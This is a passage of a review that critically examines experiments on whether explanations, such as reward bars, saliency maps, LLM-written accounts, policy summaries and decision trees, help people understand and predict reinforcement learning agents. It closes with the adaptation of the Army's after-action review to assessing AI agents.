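Q-learning assumes that the agent will take its best available action next. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, which during training was sometimes random. Suppose the best next action is worth 50 points, but one time in twenty the agent randomly attacks a friend, which is worth −300. On average, SARSA then uses a next value of 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 300 = 32.5, whereas Q-learning would use 50. The random attacks stopped after training, but the agent kept the low estimates, so it predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies.

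The saliency maps show how much one of these values changes when the program alters one property of an object:

Δ = |Q′ − Q|

It does this for five properties, which are whether an object is a tank, whether it is a friend or an enemy, whether it is a city or a fort, its size, and its health. For example, if turning the target into a friend lowered the value of the attack from 31 to −284, and giving it 30% more health lowered the value to 25, the changes would be 315 and 6 points. The colours run from black through red, orange and yellow to white.

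The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". That comparison is easy to grasp but loose, because the maps measure sensitivity and the agent has no gaze. The maps also don't show the direction of a change, so a bright fort could attract or deter the agent. The colours on each map are relative to the largest change of that kind in 16,855 games, so equally bright spots on the health map and the friend-or-enemy map may stand for very different numbers of points.

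### Better descriptions at a higher cost

People who saw both displays described the agent significantly better than the control group did. The variances that Anderson and colleagues published imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100, a substantial effect equal to about three-quarters of the typical spread in scores. People who saw only one of the displays, whichever it was, did not do significantly better than the control group.

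It is less clear which display was responsible. The half of the participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than the other half (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance. But the people who saw both displays count as bar viewers in the first comparison and map viewers in the second, so a benefit that arises only from the combination would appear in both. They also saw up to four rows of saliency maps, one for each type of reward shown, while the maps-only group saw a single row, so their advantage might come partly from the extra maps.

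In their descriptions, only eight people noted that the agent was too averse to penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars. Half of the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half is about 1 in 250. Still, more than fifty people saw the bars and did not mention the fault. Fifteen people noted that the tank became reckless when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. This is much weaker evidence, because a split of at least ten out of fifteen would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

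People with more experience of games and engineering tended to give better descriptions if they saw no explanation or only saliency maps. Experience made little difference among those who saw reward bars. The bars may have given newcomers information that experienced players could work out for themselves, though the researchers did not design the experiment to test this.

Despite the benefits, people with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand on the NASA-TLX questionnaire than people with only saliency maps (p = .007, standardised effect 0.54). People with both displays also felt more time pressure than expected from the separate effects of the two displays. One of them wrote that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor" behind the agent's moves.

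### Predictions did not improve

Success at predicting the agent varied widely between decisions. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least 75% of the control group answered correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. At decisions 10 and 12, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. The agent chose among several similar enemies and attacked one that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. Nobody in the reward-bars group predicted decision 10 correctly, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that this group needed the saliency maps to see how much the tank's own health mattered.

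Reward bars did seem to help participants predict the agent's odd habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map. At decision 4, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, and 77% of participants predicted the wrong target. Many expected the agent to attack the tank, either because it was weak or because it was dangerous. But none of the agent's six rewards was for damaging tanks, which people who studied the bars could have noticed. The two groups with reward bars were the most accurate at all three decisions that involved enemy tanks.

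At three decisions (6, 9 and 11), people with both displays did worst and the control group did best. At decision 6, one person with both displays considered the agent's health, then which objects were friends, then which enemies had the most health, and arrived at the wrong quadrant. The rule of thumb about the weakest enemy led to the right one.

No group improved over the fourteen decisions. The decisions differed in difficulty, which could hide some learning, but if people had been learning about the agent from the explanations, the groups that saw them should have become more accurate than the control group. The control group was still the most accurate at decisions 9 and 11.

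The reasons participants gave suggest why the reward bars did not help more. Many people who saw the bars tried to predict the agent's move by imagining the next set of bars. They did this far more often than people with saliency maps imagined the next map, but it did not reliably lead them to the right answer. The group with only reward bars also mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups, so the bars may have drawn their attention away from it.

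Koujalgi and colleagues also found no significant difference between the four groups when they gave partial credit for predictions, whether they scored by rank (p = .59) or by value (p = .87). When they built a statistical model of the predictions and removed the least useful variables one by one, they removed the type of explanation first.

This is evidence against a general benefit for prediction, but it does not rule out benefits in particular situations, because the rank and value tests added up each person's losses over all fourteen decisions. Anderson and colleagues had warned that combining such varied decisions would cancel out differences. In their 2021 review of the experiment, Dodge and colleagues wrote that reward bars had helped prediction more than saliency maps, but inconsistently. The decisions with enemy tanks fit that description, although the researchers chose them after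 seeing the results.

### Written explanations from a language model

Several later experiments did find gains. The largest are in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model explains the moves of a simulated rescue team. A medic and an engineer explore a grid of twenty rooms. The engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic can rescue victims once the rubble is gone. In some cases the agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. In others they explore every room first, or ignore everything and follow a fixed route.

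The method needs only a record of what an agent saw and did. A program trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. For any move, it then extracts the tree's path to that decision, which is a list of conditions such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble" or "room (0, 3) has been explored". A language model receives this list, a description of the game and a few sample explanations, and writes a short account of why the agent made the move.

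The path can show what the move alone does not. Suppose the engineer goes east, where there is both rubble and an unexplored room further on. If the path consists mostly of checks for unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably searching and will walk past the rubble. If it consists mostly of checks for rubble, the engineer will probably stop to clear it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on twenty ambiguous moves by agents that were exploring first. Its explanations identified the strategy 90% of the time when it was given the path and never when it wasn't, because without the path its explanations were based on the assumption that agents in a rescue game would start rescuing immediately.

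An explanation of this kind can still be unfaithful. In the rescue game, the trees' actions matched the agents' between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent and strategy. The system explains a move only when the two match, but a tree can arrive at the same action in a different way from the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

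The experiment with people had 29 participants, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent's moves and predicted the next one. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed incorrect, and predicted again. The explanation came from one of four sources: the language model given the path, the language model given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, a template that put the path into words, or a human expert.

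People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, with the example-based explanations or with the template. The paper gives three odds ratios for these comparisons, but its main text and its appendix match them to different comparisons:

| Odds ratio | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 14.15 | Example-based explanations | No explanation |
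| 18.14 | Template | Example-based explanations |
| 4.01 | No explanation | Template |

The appendix is more likely to be right. Everyone made predictions without an explanation, so that comparison had the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The ratio of 14.15 has the smallest of the three standard errors.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio compares the odds under two conditions. If 30% of answers were correct without an explanation, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 14.15 would raise them to 6.1, which means 86% correct, while a ratio of 4.01 would mean 63%. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on which ratio belongs to the comparison with no explanation. The estimates are also imprecise because the study was small. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals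 of about 6 to 33 for the ratio of 14.15, 5 to 61 for 18.14, and 1.5 to 11 for 4.01.

The researchers found no significant difference between the path-based explanations and the human expert's (p = .455), but the data do not support their conclusion that the two performed on a par. The test uses only the 16 pairs of answers in which a person was right with one type of explanation and wrong with the other. The p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. Only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for either side. To show that two explanations are about equally good, researchers would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

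In a separate task, people chose which of two explanations was more helpful. They clearly preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. They had no significant preference between path-based and example-based explanations, even though the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had liked an example-based explanation despite noticing that it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

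Two features of the prediction task make its gains hard to interpret. First, everyone had already predicted once without an explanation, so the second attempt also benefited from more time with the same scene. The extra time cannot explain the advantage over the other written explanations, which people also read before a second attempt. Second, people were instructed to predict the next move "based on the explanation provided". A reader told that the engineer is heading for rubble two rooms to the east can answer "east" without having learned anything about how the engineer behaves elsewhere.

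### Other experiments that found gains

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also used written explanations, but took their content from the agent's training. In their example, an agent goes down around a wall when a person expected it to take the upper route, which looks shorter. When the person asks why, the system replies, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

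To produce this, the researchers train an extra model for each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs, alongside the agent. Each model learns how strongly its source affects every state and action:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles Q-learning, but it uses one source of reward at a time and ignores whether the reward is positive or negative. When a person asks about another action, the system simulates both routes and averages each source's influence along each. For example, if the stairs have an average influence of 0.8 on the upper route and 0.2 on the lower one, while the goal's influence is about the same on both, the explanation mentions only the stairs. References to fear in the explanations describe these influence values.

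In an experiment, people who received these explanations guessed the agent's actions more accurately than people who received other standard types. They also rated the explanations as more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate. Such an explanation could also help with new situations. In the stairs example, people learn what the agent avoids and can apply that to any other route that passes stairs.

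In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked people to work out why an agent had failed. The agent tried to make coffee in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Its recipes were odd and might include lava, so that people could not rely on common sense. Before each of four attempts, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, and had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both.

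All 70 participants saw a video of each attempt and four snapshots from it. With each snapshot, 37 of the participants also saw an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the correct action. To produce these images, the researchers trained a second world model alongside the agent's ordinary one, using the same data in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state. Given the action a person wanted and its expected result, this model predicts what the world should have been like beforehand.

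Singh and colleagues report that the images significantly increased people's understanding, raised their satisfaction and trust, and lowered their workload. This could help someone who cannot retrain an agent but can move a pan back to where it was during training. But the design made the comparison unusually favourable to the images. The researchers trained the agent in worlds where nothing moved so that the images would tend to show the original layout. People who had the images could find the cause by spotting the difference between two pictures, while the control group had to infer the original layout from the agent's behaviour.

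Videos can also show the consequences of a decision. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, studied agents that drive on a motorway and earn different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right lane. Their method forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for several steps. A short video shows this alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from the real car. The researchers compared these videos with reward bars and with a combination of the two. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent gave more weight to.

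The first of their two experiments had 115 people in the analysis, each with one type of explanation for all three agents. The second had 49 people, who saw a different type for each agent. The average shares of correct answers were:

| Explanation | 115 people | 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | (not tested) |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
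| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments. In the smaller one, people always saw the combination last and could have improved with practice, but the larger one does not have this problem. Only the combination clearly beat guessing, because guessing between the two rewards in each question would be right half the time. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless describe the separate explanations as better than random.

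The low score for reward bars is surprising, since the bars are labelled with the same rewards as those in the question. One possible reason is that a bar's height depends on both how much a reward is worth and how often the agent expects to collect it. One of the agents earned 8 points for changing lanes and 5 for keeping right. If it expected to change lanes twice and spend seven steps in the right-hand lane, the bars would show 16 and 35 points before discounting, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that keeping right had the larger reward. A video of the agent leaving the right-hand lane to overtake could correct this mistake.

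People's opinions again differed from their performance. In the smaller experiment, 53% ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos of alternative outcomes first. In the larger one, the group that saw only the selected scenes gave the fewest correct answers and had the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents. They found a similar mismatch between how well the explanations helped people predict an agent's behaviour and how useful people found them for understanding it. A developer who asks users which type is most useful could therefore pick one that does little to help them predict the agent's behaviour. Separate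 tests without human participants showed that the causal explanations were not always faithful to the agent.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in when people saw explanations, but timing cannot fully account for their different results. In Four Towers, people predicted a decision before they saw any explanation of it, and the next decision usually came with a new map. In the rescue and motorway studies, people had a relevant explanation in front of them when they answered. However, people in Koujalgi and colleagues' board game could consult earlier displays while they predicted, with no clear benefit. In the rescue study, people read every type of explanation at the same point, yet the path-based ones helped much more than the template.

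How much of the answer an explanation contains seems more important. One can test this by asking whether someone who had never watched the agent could answer the question from the explanation. For the coffee-making agent, a person could do so by comparing two images. For the rescue team, a statement of the agent's destination would often be enough. The Four Towers displays did not contain the answer, because the bars for one map do not show which target the agent will choose on the next.

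An explanation that contains the answer can still be valuable, since a rescue worker beside the engineer would want to know where the engineer is going. A correct answer then shows that the person understood the explanation, but it may not show that they have learned how the agent behaves. To test that, researchers would have to remove the explanation and ask about new situations. Shymanski and colleagues did this in their Social Security study, where the gain from useful explanations was far smaller than the odds ratios in the rescue study suggest.

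The agents also differed in how easy their behaviour was to describe. The researchers wrote the rescue agents' strategies by hand, and a strategy such as "explore every room before clearing rubble" fits in one sentence. The tank agent weighed six types of expected reward and took its own health into account. In Four Towers, reward bars seemed to help most with the one habit that can be described in a sentence, ignoring enemy tanks. When there was only one enemy on the map, though, nearly everyone predicted the attack without help, so an explanation could add little. Explanations probably help most when an agent follows a simple rule that people would not expect, such as walking past rubble in a rescue mission.

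None of these experiments varied the three factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. A direct test would use one agent and one set of explanations, showing each explanation to some people before they predicted and to others afterwards. Everyone would then predict the agent's moves in new situations without any explanation. Repeating this with a simpler and a more complicated agent would show whether people can learn a policy from single decisions, or only when the policy is short enough to state outright.

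## Experiments that show or describe an agent's behaviour as a whole

Researchers can show people a selection of an agent's behaviour or write out its rules, so that people don't have to work out its policy from single decisions. Most of these experiments also set a different task from those on single decisions, asking people which of two agents is better or what is wrong with an agent. Only some ask what the agent will do next.

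### How a policy summary is made

An agent may act for thousands of steps, most of them uneventful, so a program that makes a short summary has to rank them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, ranked moments by how much the choice of action matters, judging by the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The importance I of a state s is the difference in value between the agent's best and worst available actions. The table shows I for three situations in Ms. Pac-Man, using invented values. A power pill lets her eat the ghosts for a short time.

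| Situation | Left | Right | Up | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 52 | 50 | 49 | 3 |
| Ghost coming from the left | −40 | 45 | 43 | 85 |
| Ghosts all around, power pill on the right | 20 | 90 | 30 | 70 |

A summary with room for two clips shows the second and third situations and leaves out the corridor, even if Ms. Pac-Man spends nine-tenths of the game in corridors like it. The ranking also depends on the exact formula. In the second situation she has one terrible option and two good ones, so a formula that gives the highest scores to moments with a single good action would rank the third situation first.

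High-scoring moments often look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds a moment only if it differs enough from those already in the summary. Amir and Amir found that people assessed agents' abilities better with HIGHLIGHTS than with simpler summaries, and better still with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

The formula can give a low score to the situations that a viewer most needs to see. For example, an agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar Q-values to fleeing and staying put, so the summary may omit that moment.

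### Choosing moments or marking what matters in them

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022) describes an experiment that Huber, Weitz and colleagues first published in 2021. They tested summaries with and without saliency maps on 133 people recruited online. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

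Every summary contained five moments. About half of the participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the others saw randomly chosen ones. About half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video. Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that seemed most important to the agent. They then watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play on their behalf.

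People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were significantly better at selecting the important objects than people who saw random moments, and they were more satisfied. Among participants without saliency maps, they were also significantly better at picking the stronger agent. The maps made no significant difference to either task. There was weak evidence that they improved written descriptions for people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries and helped people who saw random moments compare agents. But most participants did not mention the maps when they gave their reasons, and Huber and colleagues suspect that shifting highlights are hard to follow in a video.

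They also point out that researchers who run experiments on single decisions have to choose which ones to show, and that this choice may strongly affect what people learn. The benefit of an explanation in such a study could therefore depend partly on an unexamined choice of examples.

Choosing which agent should play is closer to real delegation than predicting a move is, but it relies on different knowledge. A viewer who sees ghosts repeatedly catch one agent can reject it without being able to predict where it will turn next. The choice is also relative, so the better agent may still be too weak to rely on. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) makes a similar point about an earlier study of a self-driving car. Examples of critical moments helped people identify the better of two policies,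 but the study did not directly test whether they could predict what the car would do.

### How striking moments can mislead

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared eleven ways of choosing which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people. Their agents played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, using floating logs. One agent played well. Another detected cars from too far away and was overcautious on the road. The third was penalised so heavily for drowning that it never tried to cross the river.

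The analysis covered 77 people, each of whom saw summaries made in six of the eleven ways. They rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers then compared the three agents' relative ratings with their relative performance over 2,000 games. In the table, 0 means that the two matched and 1 means that they were as different as possible.

| Moments in the summary | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
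|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Favourable and unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw rare moments could judge well which agents needed help, but they judged very poorly how far each could get. Seeing common moments had the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two worked well for both questions. More variety did not always help. Summaries with one moment of each type did badly, perhaps because half of their clips showed the agent in rare situations or unsure what to do. The figures depend on how the researchers converted ratings and game results into probabilities, so the large differences deserve more weight than the small ones.

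Sequeira and Gervasio did not test the HIGHLIGHTS formula, but it has a similar bias because it selects moments when a mistake would have serious consequences. A viewer who takes five narrow escapes as typical will think the agent is more reckless than it is. The researchers suggest adding overall performance figures and a short note on what the clips represent.

Better selection of clips would not solve every problem. No clip could show the third agent struggling on the river, because it never went there. Viewers thought it needed about the same amount of practice everywhere, but its main failing was that it would not jump onto a log.

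### Letting people choose what to see

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let viewers decide which moments to watch. Their agent drives on a four-lane motorway. A viewer uses drop-down menus to say how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car, get clear of it at some point, and finish in lane 4. The system turns this request into a formula:

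(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The system has already labelled every frame of its recordings with facts such as "lane 1" and "behind", so it can search the recordings for stretches that satisfy the formula. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, the system doesn't need the agent's Q-values.

In a first study, forty people recruited online tried to match requests with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options per question. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and participants did better than chance on the other two.

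The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and from then on tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI watched two clips of this and guessed what had triggered the change. Eight then tested their guesses with ASQ-IT, while the other five browsed forty HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Each answer could earn up to three points.

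| Group | First guess | Final answer | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

These scores are weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better, although Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for it. If the two tools were equally good, ASQ-IT users would still give at least four of the five correct answers about 32% of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the decline among HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users. A first guess earned two points if it listed the exact trigger among several possibilities, but the final answer had to name only one possibility and could not earn two points. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users started with two points, so their scores had to rise or fall.

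How people worked is more informative. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2. The user asked for clips of that, then for clips of the car above others in different lanes, and then checked whether being in lane 2 was enough by itself. All five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users complained of a lack of control, and three replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one. Users also found that the clips tended to show moments close to a crash but did not always include what led up to it. To rule out a wrong explanation, a person needs to see cases where the suspected trigger is present and nothing happens, but a summary of highlights is designed to leave out such uneventful moments.

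This task also connects judgement with prediction, because someone who knows the trigger can predict when the car will misbehave. But the first author sat with every participant, and the students knew far more about AI than most users would. Amitai and colleagues concede that ASQ-IT may require unnecessary effort from someone who just wants a general impression of an agent.

### Showing what an update has changed

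Some agents change in response to their users' corrections, and users may assume that the corrections helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using an agent that moves around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, the 280 people included in the analysis watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed a new policy, the one from a small ready-made set that agreed with the most corrections.

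Updates that agreed with the corrections did not always improve the agent. In one group, the system adopted every update automatically and told participants only that the agent had changed. In that group, 65% of updates raised the agent's average score over 18 test boards. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

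When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The second group accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. They wrongly generalised from the one board they saw. When an update had improved play on that board, they recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the contrasting board.

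People who saw contrasting boards also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 8.11 in the group that received only notices. They were the most willing to let the agent play for a bonus, though the difference from the same-board group was not significant (p = .068). Despite the better choices, satisfaction was about equal in the two groups, and people who saw the corrected board gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback.

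To find the most contrasting board, the system needs both policies' scores on every board, so it could simply report which policy has the higher average. A demonstration is more useful when people care about something the score leaves out, but in this experiment everyone had the same scoring rules.

The most contrasting board can also be unrepresentative. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the last. It is better by about 0.4 points per board on average, but the demonstration shows only the loss. The experiment's main tests also treated judgements as independent, although one person could make up to five. The reported p-values are therefore probably too small, but a gap of 30 percentage points is still hard to dismiss.

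### Explaining a group of agents

With several agents, people also need to know which agent does what, and in what order. This is hard to work out when each agent acts on what it can see nearby, without a central controller or a shared clock. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) combine the agents' separate records into one diagram, with an arrow from each task to any task that must come later.

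Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble, robot 2 fetches a jack, and the two then lift a beam together. Robot 3 puts out a fire elsewhere. The diagram has arrows from the rubble and the jack to the beam, but none between the fire and the beam, because no robot's record shows which came first. If a user asks when robots 1 and 2 lift the beam, the system could answer that they must clear the rubble and fetch the jack first, and that someone *may* need to put out the fire. It can also explain why the agents did not do a task in a particular situation, by comparing it with situations in which they did and listing the missing conditions.

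In the first of two studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and what order the tasks had to happen in. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on the combined diagrams, and 3.10 with a separate flowchart for each robot. The researchers told participants their scores before asking for ratings, but participants rated the summaries significantly higher than the flowcharts only for completeness.

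The second study scored 21 participants on prediction. They did far better with the new answers than with answers that merged each robot's separate reasons, with standardised effects of 2.2 to 3.0. The "why not" questions were the most demanding test. Participants read why the robots had not done a task on one map, then used this to predict what would happen on another, so they could not take the answer directly from the explanation.

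These large effects are relative to a poor alternative. The merged answers could leave out conditions that involved several robots or include irrelevant ones, and they never used the word "may". The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much the new answers improved on people's unaided predictions. The scenario was also small, with four robots and four tasks. In a computer test with four robots and nineteen tasks in a warehouse, the answer to a "when" question was one that few people could use, with 153 conditions, all marked "may".

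### The same policy as a tree, text or program

If a policy is simple enough, a person can read all of it. Tambwekar and Gombolay presented a policy for a car on a three-lane motorway as a decision tree, as plain text, as simplified text with indentation, and as a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same rules, so any difference between them came from the format.

The analysis covered 231 people recruited online, each of whom saw one format. They watched four eight-second videos and predicted the car's next few actions, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. They then answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them. One of the scores combined accuracy with confidence:

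score = Σ (confidence after × result after) − Σ (confidence before × result before)

Each answer counts as +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1. A person who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right one with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points. Someone who was right both times but became more confident also gains, so part of the score can reflect reassurance rather than more correct answers.

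The tree helped most. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the plain text. The tree and the program both beat the simplified text on the combined score, yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than either. They found the program the hardest to use, and one participant called it "functionally useless". The formats made no significant difference to trust.

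The more computing experience participants had, the worse text did relative to trees and programs, both in predictions and in ratings, though only 46 participants reported any such experience. The researchers also showed half of the participants an introductory video in which the car crashed, and the other half one in which it finished safely. The crash worsened people's attitude to the agent but did not affect how well they predicted its behaviour.

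The tree's advantage is compatible with the rescue experiment, in which people predicted well from written explanations, because those explanations covered one move and left out rules that did not apply to it. In the motorway study, the text described the whole policy, and readers had to find the relevant sentence themselves. A tree makes this search easier because each question they answer rules out a branch.

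These results apply to policies that fit on a page. The motorway tree was only three levels deep, and a person had specified its rules, so the explanation matched the car's policy exactly. Even then, someone could follow the branches and correctly predict that the car would speed up, without noticing that a careful driver would brake.

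## After-action review for AI and the first studies of people using it

In the experiments described so far, researchers varied what people saw and mostly left them to decide how to use it, which some did better than others. When students looked for the trigger that caused a simulated car to crash, one checked each suspected condition in turn, while three who browsed highlights replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one.

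The Oregon State group came to see this as a general problem. According to Dodge and colleagues, people in their studies had to invent a procedure for studying the agent as well as understand it, and inventing the procedure drained their energy. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* that people who improvise may also reach different conclusions about the same agent only because they used different procedures. The group therefore adapted the US Army's after-action review, which organisations already use to review people, and called the result After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), gives the fullest account.

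### The Army's after-action review

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces after-action review to dissatisfaction with umpires. Until the early 1970s, an umpire decided the outcome of a mock assault from factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and later lectured the soldiers on their mistakes. Soldiers doubted the verdicts and resented the lectures.

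A new kind of exercise, introduced in 1973, supplied better facts. Soldiers wore numbered helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To "hit" an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. In early trials, participants gathered without being asked to work out what had happened. The Army's researchers built on these gatherings and on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall had held with soldiers straight after battles in the Second World War.

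In the resulting review, a unit discusses what happened, why it happened and how to do better. The discussion leader, usually a trainer who observed the exercise, asks open questions but leaves the conclusions to the unit. In Morrison and Meliza's example, the enemy destroys a tank platoon on open ground because another platoon failed to give it covering fire. The company establishes that its plan called for this cover, then finds that the covering platoon reached its position late. The company may then decide to coordinate movement and covering fire differently.

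After-action reviews seem to work well for people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average standardised effect of 0.79. An earlier meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.67 on task performance. Reviews helped more when people had an objective record of events, such as a video.

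The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. *Debriefing*, a guide from Australian Catholic University, rates the quality of the larger meta-analysis as fairly low. The meta-analysis mixed different study designs, including before-and-after comparisons, and did not analyse how much results varied between studies. Its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. *After-Action Reviews* (2021), QIC-WD's summary for US child welfare agencies, lists attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence among the outcomes, but people can feel more confident without having learned much.

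The main idea behind AAR/AI is that a fixed structure helps, but the evidence for this is also mixed. Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but that the two worked about equally well in healthcare.

### Reviewing an agent instead of a team

In the Army, a team discusses its own actions so that it can do better next time, whereas in AAR/AI one person, the assessor, reviews an agent's actions to learn how it behaves and decide when to rely on it. A platoon leader who arrived late can tell the others what caused the delay, but the agent takes no part in the review, so the review has to include an explanation of its decisions. The results from human training concern people who improve their own work, so they don't automatically carry over to people assessing an agent.

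The review has seven steps, which Dodge and colleagues based on a version for medical simulations. The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6, the inner loop, throughout the session. The table shows what each step is for and what the facilitator, a researcher, did in the first study.

| Step | Purpose | What the facilitator did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Settle how the evaluation will work and what the situation is | Gave a tutorial on the task and the game |
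| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | Make clear what the agent is trying to achieve | Explained the agent's aims in the game |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | Bring out the assessor's own intentions before the result is known | Asked what the assessor thought should happen over the following three rounds |
| 4. Identify what happened | Establish the facts | Played three rounds, then asked for a brief account of them |
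| 5. Examine why it happened | Look for causes in the game, then in the agent's reasoning | Asked why the rounds went as they did, had the assessor note anything good, bad or interesting on a card, then showed the explanation and asked why the agent acted as it did |
| 6. Formalise learning about these decisions | Decide whether to delegate, and what to improve | Asked whether the assessor would let the agent make these decisions, and this category of decisions, on their behalf, and what they would change |
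| 7. Formalise learning overall | Take stock of what went well or badly and what to do differently | Gave the assessor a final questionnaire |

Step 3 departs furthest from the Army's method. For soldiers, the commander's plan sets out what was supposed to happen, and it exists before the exercise starts. An assessor has no such plan for the agent and uses their own expectations instead. But "should" in the question is ambiguous. Anna, who is good at spotting patterns, might say what she expects the agent to do, while Carla, the strong player, might say what a good player would do. If the agent then does something else, Anna has learned that she misunderstood it, whereas Carla may have found a mistake in its play.

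### The agent and its look-ahead tree

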